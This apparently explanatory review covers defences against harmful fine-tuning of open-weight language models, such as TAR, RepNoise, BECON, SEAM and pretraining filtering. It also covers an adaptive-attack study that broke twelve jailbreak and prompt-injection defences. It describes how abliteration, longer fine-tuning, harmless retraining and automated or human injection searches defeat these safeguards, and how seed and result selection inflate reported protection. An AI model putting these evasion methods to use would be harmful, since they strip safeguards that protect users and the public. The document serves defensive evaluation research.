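The second checkpoint had also lost knowledge of harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and it often replied with nonsense. To quantify this, they measured how well GPT-2, an older language model, could predict the answers. GPT-2's average *perplexity* was 3.8 on the original model's answers, 5.0 on the first TAR checkpoint's and 16.4 on the second's. A perplexity of 16 means that GPT-2 was about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 16 equally likely tokens at each step.

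The stray biology texts had probably been protecting both harmless and dangerous knowledge from unlearning. Removing them improved the unlearning but left ordinary biology less protected, much as a retain set fails to protect abilities it doesn't cover.

The damage went far beyond biology:

| Test | Original model | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
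| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

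The developers had measured ability with MMLU, but the model often wrote nonsense on several of the other tests. The last two rows show that training the model to forget dangerous biology made it more likely to answer other harmful requests, probably because this also undid some of its refusal training.

Other researchers found a large loss of ability when they applied the TAR recipe. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained a refusal version of TAR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's MMLU score fell from 68.0 to 47.4, a loss of almost half its original margin over guessing. A model they trained on the same data with SEAM, a rival defence, scored 63.0.

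On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the 8-billion-parameter TAR model lost less. Its score for overlap with reference answers fell from 31.6 to 28.9, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. Smaller models did worse. The 1-billion-parameter model's overlap score fell from 29.0 to 22.9, and its refusals rose from 0.5% to 5.4%.

These figures show what can happen when someone reuses TAR's recipe, not how the developers' own checkpoint performs. Kuo and colleagues ran 750 rounds of simulated attacks, the number TAR's developers had used for removing knowledge, but the developers had used only 100 for refusals. Kuo and colleagues also simulated shorter attacks, of 4 to 16 steps rather than 64. Either difference could have changed how much ability the model lost.

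### The developers' reply

In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the mistake in the retain set. They also confirmed that the order of the attacker's data changed the outcome of 1,000-step attacks, and explained why they had missed this.

The cause was a bug in a Hugging Face software library, which replaced the seeds they chose for shuffling training data with a default seed. As a result, their test attacks presented the data only in orders that had already occurred during defence training. After fixing the bug, they saw the same variation between runs as Qi and colleagues had.

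At 500 steps, however, TAR's developers found that nearly all the attacks failed consistently, whatever the order of the data. The revised results are averages over three runs with different seeds. They also stress that TAR had trained the model against simulated attacks of only 64 steps, so its protection extended to attacks nearly eight times as long. When they varied the length of the simulated attacks between 8 and 64 steps, the protection lasted for more steps if the simulated attacks were longer.

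The fine-tuning attacks by Qi and colleagues ran for 1,000 steps, so they don't refute the narrower claim. But an attack can still work in one of three runs without this being visible in the average.

The protection also depends on which attacks the developers simulate. An earlier version of TAR failed against attacks that trained the model first on harmless text and then on biology. These attacks raised the WMDP score to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short attack of this type to TAR's training, the score fell to 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can repair weaknesses as they find them. That is useful while a model is still in development, but developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

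### Low WMDP scores and hidden knowledge

A WMDP score near 25% is the usual evidence that unlearning has worked. If a model can answer a fraction *k* of the questions and picks at random among the four options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The original Llama 3's biology score of 70.5% therefore implies that it could answer about 61% of the questions. The first TAR checkpoint appeared able to answer almost none in the standard format, but its score of 45% in the chat format implies that it could answer about 27%.

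A model can score badly on a multiple-choice test even though the knowledge is still in its weights. It may fail to output the letter of the right answer, or it may produce nonsense whenever a question mentions biology. Qi and colleagues suggest testing for real unlearning by fine-tuning the model on data unrelated to the missing knowledge. If the knowledge comes back, it must still have been in the weights, because the new data didn't contain it.

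Both defences failed against fine-tuning on data that was meant to be harmless. Fine-tuning TAR on its own retain set, which was supposed to contain none of the forgotten material, restored much of the model's WMDP biology score. RepNoise lost most of its protection after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, although Rosati and colleagues had reported that it could mitigate such attacks. The newer results come from five runs on each of two harmless datasets, scored on three collections of harmful requests. A model that withstood this fine-tuning might still have hidden knowledge that other data could bring back.

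WMDP scores can also mislead because the questions test expert knowledge close to dangerous topics, not the dangerous information itself. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon.

In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) show what happens to the score when a model stops working altogether. They attacked eleven open-weight models for 500 steps, testing them every 100. They measured safety as the share of WMDP biology questions a model got wrong, and capability as its average score on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. Their overall score multiplies safety by capability at each test and averages the results over the attack.

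The second TAR checkpoint came last, scoring 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Llama 3.1 8B, with no added defence, scored 0.316. TAR's average safety was high, at 0.917, but only because it got about 92% of the WMDP questions wrong. Random guessing would have got 75% wrong, so the model probably often failed to choose an option. Its average capability was 0.144, which is also worse than guessing on most of the questions.

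This ranking doesn't show that TAR is the easiest defence to remove. A model left with 70% on WMDP biology and a capability of 0.65 after a fully successful attack would score 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, which is higher than TAR's average. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that attacks leave TAR models with little general ability, and considered this the attacker's problem. They are right from a defender's point of view, because an attacker gains little from a model that can't answer questions on any subject. But such a model's low WMDP score isn't evidence that it has forgotten biology in particular.

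### Longer attacks on newer defences

Researchers have proposed many other defences against retraining since TAR and RepNoise. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen, including these two, and sorted them by their aim. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while the others let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse as it does. In their view, all fifteen share the weakness of assuming a limited attacker, such as one who makes only small changes to the weights or trains for only a few steps, when nothing forces a real attacker to stay within those limits after the model is released.

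They tested six of the fifteen defences, but not TAR or RepNoise, on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B. Every attack made three passes over the same 9,000 harmful questions and answers, in 3,375 steps. Using three learning rates made 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. A judge model called StrongREJECT scored answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

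In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. The defences usually didn't delay the attack much either. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did without a defence.

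Even so, "more harmful than at release" is an easy standard to meet, and some runs met it without giving the attacker a useful model. The table gives four examples at the highest learning rate. Ability is the average score on 600 questions from four standard tests.

| Defence | Model | Harmfulness | Ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Llama 2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP | Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
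| VAA | Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA | Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Vaccine failed completely on Llama 2, since the attacked model was more harmful and more capable than before. CTRAP is supposed to make the model's ability collapse during an attack, but Zephyr lost only about seven points. VAA did damage Qwen3, which scored about as well as guessing after the attack.

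VAA on Zephyr was the only clear case in which a defence held, and it did so at all three learning rates. But the defence also sharply reduced the model's score on the ability tests, from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. VAA didn't hold on Qwen3, so its success on Zephyr is weak evidence about how it would do on other models.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single seed, which matters because shuffling the data had changed the results for TAR and RepNoise. A rise in all 72 runs is very unlikely to be chance, but the score of any one defence on one model could easily change with another seed. The ability questions came from kinds of test that can miss damage to written answers, so some attacked models may have been less useful than their scores suggest. The researchers also can't say whether VAA would protect Zephyr during an even longer attack.

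These attacks are hard to compare with TAR's 500 steps because the number of examples per step varies. Each step here used eight examples, for a total of 27,000, counting repeats. Many of the attacks on TAR used 32 or 64 examples per step, so 500 steps would cover 16,000 or 32,000. The attacks are therefore similar in size when measured by the number of examples.

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, found that simulating longer attacks gives longer protection, which suggests that defenders could train for longer too. Zloczower and colleagues reply that the defender must decide how much training to do before release, while the attacker sees the result and then chooses how long to continue. A defence could still succeed by making retraining cost almost as much as building a new model. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that attackers can't spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining,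 the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. But even a few thousand steps of fine-tuning cost far less than that, so attackers could afford a wide range of attacks that none of these tests covers.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Another approach is to stop the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. These models did badly on questions about the missing material, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

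The developers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. By the developers' comparison, this was more than ten times what earlier defences added after pretraining could withstand. Filtering also avoids a problem that defeated both TAR and RepNoise, because harmless fine-tuning can bring back knowledge hidden in a model but not knowledge the model never had.

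Dahlgren and Muhamed provide weaker evidence. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini scored highest of the models they evaluated, and they suggest that its carefully selected, largely artificial training data made it harder to attack. They didn't test this explanation, and a model can also score higher on their measure simply by being more capable.

Filtering also has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. An attacker with enough suitable text could train for longer than 10,000 steps. Filtering suits harms that depend on specialist knowledge, but it is unlikely to prevent harassment or simple scams, which require little knowledge that a useful model could do without. Developers have to filter before pretraining, so the method can't protect an existing model unless they retrain it from scratch.

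## How choosing what to report changes a result: the random-seed case

RepNoise, one of the defences against retraining that Qi and colleagues broke, seemed to beat a newer defence, BECON, in some of the BECON paper's tests. Those tests used a single random seed. When BECON's developers repeated two of them with more seeds, most of RepNoise's advantage disappeared.

BECON is also meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 7B so that its loss on harmful examples is nearly flat around the released weights, which gives an attacker's training little slope to follow. They then fine-tuned the defended models on harmful answers and asked them 699 harmful questions. The scores below are the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged, so lower is better.

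| Attack | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes through the data | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| 20 passes through the data | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

The paper's main tables contain only the first seed, the only one on which RepNoise did better. The averages don't show that BECON is better either. After 20 passes BECON leads by 7 points, but with only three seeds, RepNoise's average has a standard error of about 9 points. At the higher learning rate the two are almost level. The clearest difference is that RepNoise's results vary far more. An attacker who keeps the most harmful of three runs would get scores of 44 and 46 with RepNoise, compared with 27 and 34 with BECON.

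BECON's developers had an interest in the outcome, and they chose which two tests to repeat. They describe these as the settings where RepNoise had done better, but their main tables show that RepNoise also led after 50 passes (43.35 against 50.21) and at one of the highest learning rates (52.36 against 54.79). They repeated the two tests where RepNoise led by the most and none that BECON had won. An unusually good score is often partly luck, so repeating only a rival's best results tends to make the rival look worse.

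The RepNoise settings may not have suited the test. Nguyen and colleagues used the loss weights that RepNoise's developers had tuned on the chat version of Llama 2, but trained on about half as many examples. Still, the seed doesn't affect their broader result that both defences had failed after 100 passes, with scores of 55.79 for RepNoise and 52.50 for BECON.

### RepNoise's choice of seed

Rosati and colleagues had noticed the same problem when they developed RepNoise. An appendix to their paper gives harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1, for three seeds:

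| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, middle learning rate | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 examples, highest learning rate | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 examples, highest learning rate | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The undefended model scored 0.73 or 0.74 after each of these attacks, so RepNoise gave no protection in three of the nine runs. In the appendix, the text states that the defence withstood attacks with 10,000 examples at every usable learning rate on seed 17, but the table shows the defence failing on that seed.

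Rosati and colleagues say they left averages over seeds out of the main paper because the results were so sensitive to the seed, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. But that sensitivity is a reason to report several seeds, since a reader can't estimate the spread from one run. They still published the unfavourable runs, which many papers don't.

The next sentence in the appendix states that "the random seeds were cherry-picked" because all reporting used the standard seed of 42. The word "not" is most likely missing. The sentence begins with "However", straight after the admitted limitation, and using a standard seed would be a reason to deny cherry-picking. Another appendix also describes 42 as "chosen randomly and not optimized against".

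An arbitrary seed can still produce a selected result if researchers tune the other settings around it. Rosati and colleagues searched over five values of one loss weight, six of another, seven learning rates and three training lengths, for 630 possible combinations. Small changes to the chosen settings made the defence fail. In the attack that used 10,000 examples and the highest learning rate, doubling the defence's own learning rate raised the harmfulness score from 0.12 to 0.74, and a second pass through the defence data raised it to 0.78.

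That attack also appears in the paper's main results. If the search used seed 42 throughout, as the appendix implies, it would have favoured settings that happened to work with that seed. This would explain why those settings failed against the same attack with both other seeds, although two seeds are too few to be sure.

The paper also reports that RepNoise's advantage over other defences is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The main table has only six attacked scores per defence, too few for the test used to give such a small p-value, so the test probably compared answers to individual questions. Such a test can show that one trained model gave safer answers than another, but not that training the defence again would produce a model as good.

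### The arithmetic of picking the best result

Suppose a team develops ten variants of a defence that are all equally good. The true attack success rate is 20% for each, and the team tests each one on 100 harmful prompts. The standard error of a measured rate is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. Some variants will score 24% and others 16% by chance. The lowest of ten independent results is, on average, about 1.54 standard errors below the true rate, so the team should expect its best variant to score about 14%. If another team tests that variant on 100 new prompts, the expected score is 20% again. The defence hasn't become worse, and neither team made a mistake in its measurements.

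In general, the best of *k* equally good variants scores about

*p* − *c*ₖ · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the true rate, *n* is the number of prompts and *c*ₖ depends on how many variants the team tried. With 500 prompts instead of 100, the best of ten would score about 17%. With 100 prompts but a hundred variants, it would score about 11%.

This calculation assumes the errors are independent, but teams usually test all their variants on the same prompts, so a set that happens to be easy for one variant will often be easy for the others too. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would raise the expected best score from 14% to about 16%.

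Real variants also differ in quality. If their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, as large as the measurement error, the best of ten would have a measured rate of about 11% but a true rate of about 16%. Choosing it is sensible because it is probably better than average, but about half of its measured lead over the average variant would disappear in a new test.

For RepNoise, most of the variation comes from the seed. A score of 30% on 699 questions has a standard error of less than 2 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 15 points in one of BECON's tests and 20 in the other. With a standard deviation of 15, the best of three seeds would look about 13 points better than the average. Training the model again with other seeds would help, but adding test questions would only measure the same lucky model more precisely.

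Extra training runs cost money. Nguyen and colleagues used one seed for their main open-weight tests to save computing time, as a single training run took 5.7 hours for BECON and 2.6 hours for RepNoise. But their appendix shows that repeating a few of the most important tests is affordable.

### Choices before publication

When a team tunes a defence on the same benchmark it uses for its results, every setting it tries is another variant it could report. The usual protection is to choose settings on a separate validation set and use the test set only once, for the final measurement. This works only if the sets share no examples. Nguyen and colleagues report that the BeaverTails sets used in earlier work for the defence, the attack and the final test overlapped, so they built new ones without overlaps.

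The same arithmetic applies to the released checkpoint. If a team trains several models and uploads the one with the best score, people who download it get that model and can test it again to measure how good it really is. People who train their own model with the same recipe get a new random result, which will be worse on average if the uploaded model really was better than the others.

Teams also choose which attacks to show. Rosati and colleagues found that an attack using 10,000 examples and a learning rate about four times the highest in their main table defeated RepNoise, with a score of 0.74. They put this result in the appendix and explained that the main table was meant to show settings where other methods succeeded. They mention in the abstract that RepNoise is sometimes ineffective, but the main table shows six attacks and no RepNoise failures.

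The choice of defences to compare against matters as much. BECON's main open-weight tables compare it only with TAR and RepNoise. An appendix adds Booster, an earlier defence that is also meant to slow harmful training. Booster had a lower harmful score than BECON in five of the six tests that varied the length of the attack, though never by more than 3.15 points. BECON did better in five of the six tests that varied the learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues correctly emphasise that only BECON ranked in the top three of five methods in every test, but a different summary of the same figures would make BECON and Booster look about equal.

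These choices can affect the result more when the test set is small. With 150 prompts, two equally good defences could let through 45% and 55% of attacks. Beyer and colleagues found papers that use only 40 or 50 prompts from a larger collection, and many papers don't properly explain how the prompts were chosen. A team could pick those prompts for a good reason, such as removing duplicates, and still end up with a set that favours its method.

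The choice of judge can shift the result further. When Beyer and colleagues compared two popular automated judges on more than 5 million answers, the measured success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular models. Judging errors can also make a defence look worse than it is. They cite earlier work in which judges wrongly flagged more answers from circuit-breaker models than from ordinary ones.

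Even looking for bugs can introduce selection. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling the invisible spaces in a model's input could cut an automated attack's success rate by 28%. Developers have an obvious reason to search the code for mistakes when their defence fails, but they may not think to check whether the attack was broken when the defence appears to work. Errors that make defences look good are therefore more likely to reach publication.

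### Which papers appear

Selection can happen even if every team tests one defence once and reports it honestly. Imagine that 40 teams each test a useless defence on 100 prompts, and that attacks succeed 20% of the time with or without it. Each team has about a 2.5% chance of measuring an attack success rate of 12% or less, so on average one of the 40 will find that the defence appears to reduce successful attacks by at least 40%. If that team publishes and the other 39 don't, the published record will show a useless defence as effective.

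Direct evidence that machine-learning researchers publish selectively comes from a different subject, solving the equations that describe fluids. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper that compared the speed of a machine-learning method with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 82 they found, 76 reported that machine learning was faster, four that it was slower and two that the results were similar or mixed.

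The 93% success rate may overstate how good the methods are, because 60 of the 76 papers reporting success had used a weak baseline, such as a slow standard method or one set to be far more accurate than the comparison required. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. Three of the 76 papers gave the result against a weaker baseline in the abstract and the result against a stronger one only later. This is *outcome reporting bias*, in which researchers make several comparisons and emphasise the favourable ones.

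These percentages can't be applied directly to AI safety, but testing a defence against a weak attack is much like comparing a new method in fluids research with a slow numerical method. Both make the new method look better without any false measurement.

Psychology offers a more direct comparison because some of its journals accept *Registered Reports*, which they agree to publish before anyone knows the results. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 96% of 152 standard psychology papers had positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Publication bias may not explain the whole gap, since researchers might choose Registered Reports for ideas they already doubt, but it is hard to believe that 96% of the hypotheses psychologists normally test are correct.

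*Position* (2024) argues for publishing more negative results in machine learning, and blames the shortage on gatekeeping and incentives that reward positive findings. Some outlets accept failures, including "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", a workshop at the major machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Reporting a defence that failed in its developers' own tests could save other teams months of work, but the developers have little to gain from writing it up.

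### Counting the best of 96 attacks

Researchers who retest defences also choose what to count. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM. SEAM is meant to make a model's general ability collapse if someone trains it on harmful data. One of their attacks, abliteration, edits a model's weights to weaken its refusals without further training. It has 96 possible settings on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model they used. In their main results, they count the attack as successful on a prompt if any of the 96 settings produced an answer the judge flagged as harmful.

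They also measured success with fewer tries. The table compares one setting chosen at random, one or ten settings chosen for their success on separate validation prompts, and the full search.

| Defence | Prompts | One random setting | One validated setting | Ten validated settings | Best of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | BeaverTails | 4% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| SEAM | AdvBench | 4% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
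| SEAM | HarmBench | 5% | 8% | 93% | 93% |
| TAR | BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| TAR | AdvBench | 13% | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| TAR | HarmBench | 30% | 40% | 61% | 77% |

For SEAM on BeaverTails, a paper could therefore report the same attack's success rate as 4%, 58% or 73%. The rate is 4% if the attacker picks a setting blindly and tries once, which is unrealistic for someone who has the model's weights. It is 58% if the attacker experiments first and then uses one edited model for every request. It is 73% if the attacker tries up to 96 edited models on each request and can recognise when one has worked.

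Best-of-many scoring is the right measure for a worst-case claim about an open-weight model, because the attacker can run the model in private, no one limits the number of attempts, and one useful answer may be enough. Kuo and colleagues give a similar reason for using it, though they acknowledge the full search may overstate the strength of a single attack. On SEAM, an attacker doesn't need the full search, because ten well-chosen settings did almost as well on all three sets of prompts.

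The best-of-96 result is a poor measure of how often a model would cause harm in ordinary use, and it can overstate the danger if the attacker can't recognise a correct answer. A person who wants an insult can easily choose the best of 96 answers, but someone who wants technical instructions beyond their knowledge may get many answers that comply with the request but disagree with each other. The judge in these tests checked whether answers were harmful, which doesn't establish that the instructions would work.

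Beyer and colleagues point out that repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, 96 harmless answers would have a 62% chance of producing at least one false success. A single validated setting with only one answer per prompt already reached 58%, so such errors can't explain most of SEAM's 73%, but they could account for some of the difference between the two figures.

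One way to limit this problem is to separate choosing an answer from scoring it. Chouldechova and colleagues compare two ways of scoring repeated attempts. In the first, the attacker's own scoring program picks the most promising answer and a separate judge decides whether it is harmful. In the second, the same judge does both, so the attacker gets credit for the judge's mistakes. Kuo and colleagues' full search works the second way, because it counts any answer the judge flags.

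Comparisons also need the same number of attempts on each side. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival with a new treatment to three-year survival with an old one, which would be unfair even if the trial were very large. The main results for SEAM on BeaverTails have a similar problem. Abliteration succeeded on 73% of prompts, but it had 96 tries at each. Another simple attack succeeded on 6%, and 2% succeeded without an attack, both with one try per prompt. The gap between 6% and 73% therefore exaggerates how much stronger abliteration is.

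Each model was tested under the same 96 settings, which makes the defences easier to compare. Abliteration succeeded on 85% of BeaverTails prompts against the undefended Llama model, 73% with SEAM and 26% with TAR. SEAM helped only a little, while TAR helped much more but greatly reduced the model's general ability.

Two of the HarmBench results call for more caution. A single setting chosen on validation data succeeded against SEAM only 8% of the time, while the best of five reached 90%, so a setting chosen this way can still be a bad choice. Against TAR, the full search reached 77% in the comparison of budgets but only 33% in the paper's main results. The two figures are supposed to describe the same search, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

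### Which defences researchers retest

Retested defences aren't a random sample of published ones. A defence is easier to retest if its developers released a checkpoint and working code, and a retest attracts more attention if the defence is well known or its claims are striking. McGreivy and Hakim likewise concentrated on highly cited papers when they repeated comparisons, so their seven wins out of ten can't serve as an estimate for the whole field. Retests that cover many defences at once have the same limitation, because someone still chose which defences to include.

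Defences chosen for their striking results are more likely to disappoint when retested, for the same reason that the best of ten equally good variants tends to score lower in a new test. Researchers may also retest a defence because they already suspect a weakness. That is a good use of their time, but it makes the failure rate among retested defences higher than it would be if they were picked at random.

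Selective publication can then exaggerate the failure rate again. Suppose that 40% of all defences would fail a thorough retest and that researchers retest 20 at random. They would expect eight to fail and twelve to hold up. If they publish 90% of the failures but only 30% of the successes, they would publish about seven failures and four successes. Two-thirds of the published retests would then report a broken defence, although the true rate is 40%. These publication rates are invented, but a paper that breaks a well-known defence is probably easier to publish than one that confirms it works.

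This bias affects estimates of how many defences fail, but it doesn't make a demonstrated attack less real. It also gives no reason to trust defences that nobody has retested, because their original results went through the same selection of settings, seeds and attacks.

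## Twelve defences retested against adaptive attackers

In the late 2010s, researchers published many promising defences for image classifiers, which are programs that label the contents of a picture. Other researchers soon broke most of the defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. Some of them have since done the same to defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

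### Adversarial examples in image recognition

An *adversarial example* is an image that an attacker has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a classifier mislabel it. The attacker's program finds one by repeatedly calculating which small changes to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error, then making them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier, and evaded them all. One method added an extra category, "adversarial", to a classifier of handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of the altered images when the attacker didn't know about it. When the same attack was aimed at the defended classifier, it succeeded every time, and the changes to the images only had to be about 10% larger than without the defence.

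Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven of them disrupted the calculation attackers use to decide how to change the pixels, for example by adding randomness. The usual attacks then failed, although adversarial examples still existed. Attacks adapted to the disruption defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. One randomised defence had kept the classifier 32.8% accurate against its developers' own best attack, and they had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". The adapted attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

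The other two defences did as well as their developers had claimed. The stronger one used *adversarial training*, which trains the model at every step on new attacks against its current version. Its classifier still labelled 47% of images correctly when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 256.

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from recent conferences. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack works on every defence, so a tester has to study each one and look for its weak point. They contacted all the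 developers, and every team that replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up in tests. But it is hard to apply to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and protects only against the kind of image change used in training.

### The twelve defences and their attackers

Nasr and colleagues chose well-known defences that work in different ways, and sorted them into four families:

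- The prompt defences were Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO, which uses an automated search to find protective wording.
- The trained defences were circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.
- The detectors were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's commercial product Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls.

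The researchers attacked each defence with the methods they thought most likely to work. One method, used only on RPO, needed access to the model's internal calculations. In another, a language model with no safety training generated attacks, received the defended system's responses and had its weights updated to favour the attacks that worked. The researchers also gave this model each paper's explanation of its defence. A third method used an ordinary commercial model to revise earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. Against detectors, this method also used the detector's confidence score.

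The fourth method was a public contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge came from AgentDojo, the collection of agent tasks. Participants wrote text for the agent to read, watched what it did and tried again. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

### Results of the retest

Five of the twelve defences had these results:

| Defence | Task for the attacker | Success with weaker attacks | Success with adaptive attacks |
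|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreaks from HarmBench | – | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks from HarmBench | 8% on average over eight attacks, in tests by Yousefpour and colleagues | 100% |
| StruQ | Making the model print a set phrase | At most 2% with hand-written attacks, 58% with GCG, in the developers' tests | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Hijacking an agent in AgentDojo | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Making the model do a different language task | Almost no attacks missed, in the developers' tests | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

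The StruQ result is less of a reversal than it looks, given the figure StruQ's developers reported for GCG. The difference between the original and retested results is much larger for circuit breakers.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. This matters because an attacking program can raise its score without achieving the attacker's aim, as happened during the work on StruQ.

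They tested the other seven defences on 80 AgentDojo cases with four models. Each cell in the next table gives the success rate of AgentDojo's standard fixed attack, followed by that of the adaptive search. Meta SecAlign is listed as a model because it is a version of Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the share of all 97 AgentDojo tasks that Gemini completed when not under attack.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
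|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% | 72% |
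| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% | 58% |

The paper's summary says that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against two prompt defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, from as low as 1% to above 95%. But the 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, only 5% of the fixed attacks succeeded against it. On Gemini, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%, so even a test with fixed attacks would have shown that it did little for that model.

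GPT-5 Mini withstood every fixed attack without any added defence, so a static test could not have shown whether a defence helped. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model and in 47% with Spotlighting. A difference of 28 points over 80 cases is hard to explain by the choice of cases, which counts against Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompt defences add no protection. But the difference could still come from the search itself, whose results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues also believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

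PIGuard was the most resistant of the seven on three of the four models, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks when PIGuard was in use. This fits Liu's finding that PIGuard's false alarms would have stopped most AgentDojo tasks.

Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew its design. On Llama, the search succeeded in 76% of cases with no information about the defence and in 95% with full information.

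Contest participants together beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, people succeeded in 100% and the search in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

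### Why static tests overstate protection
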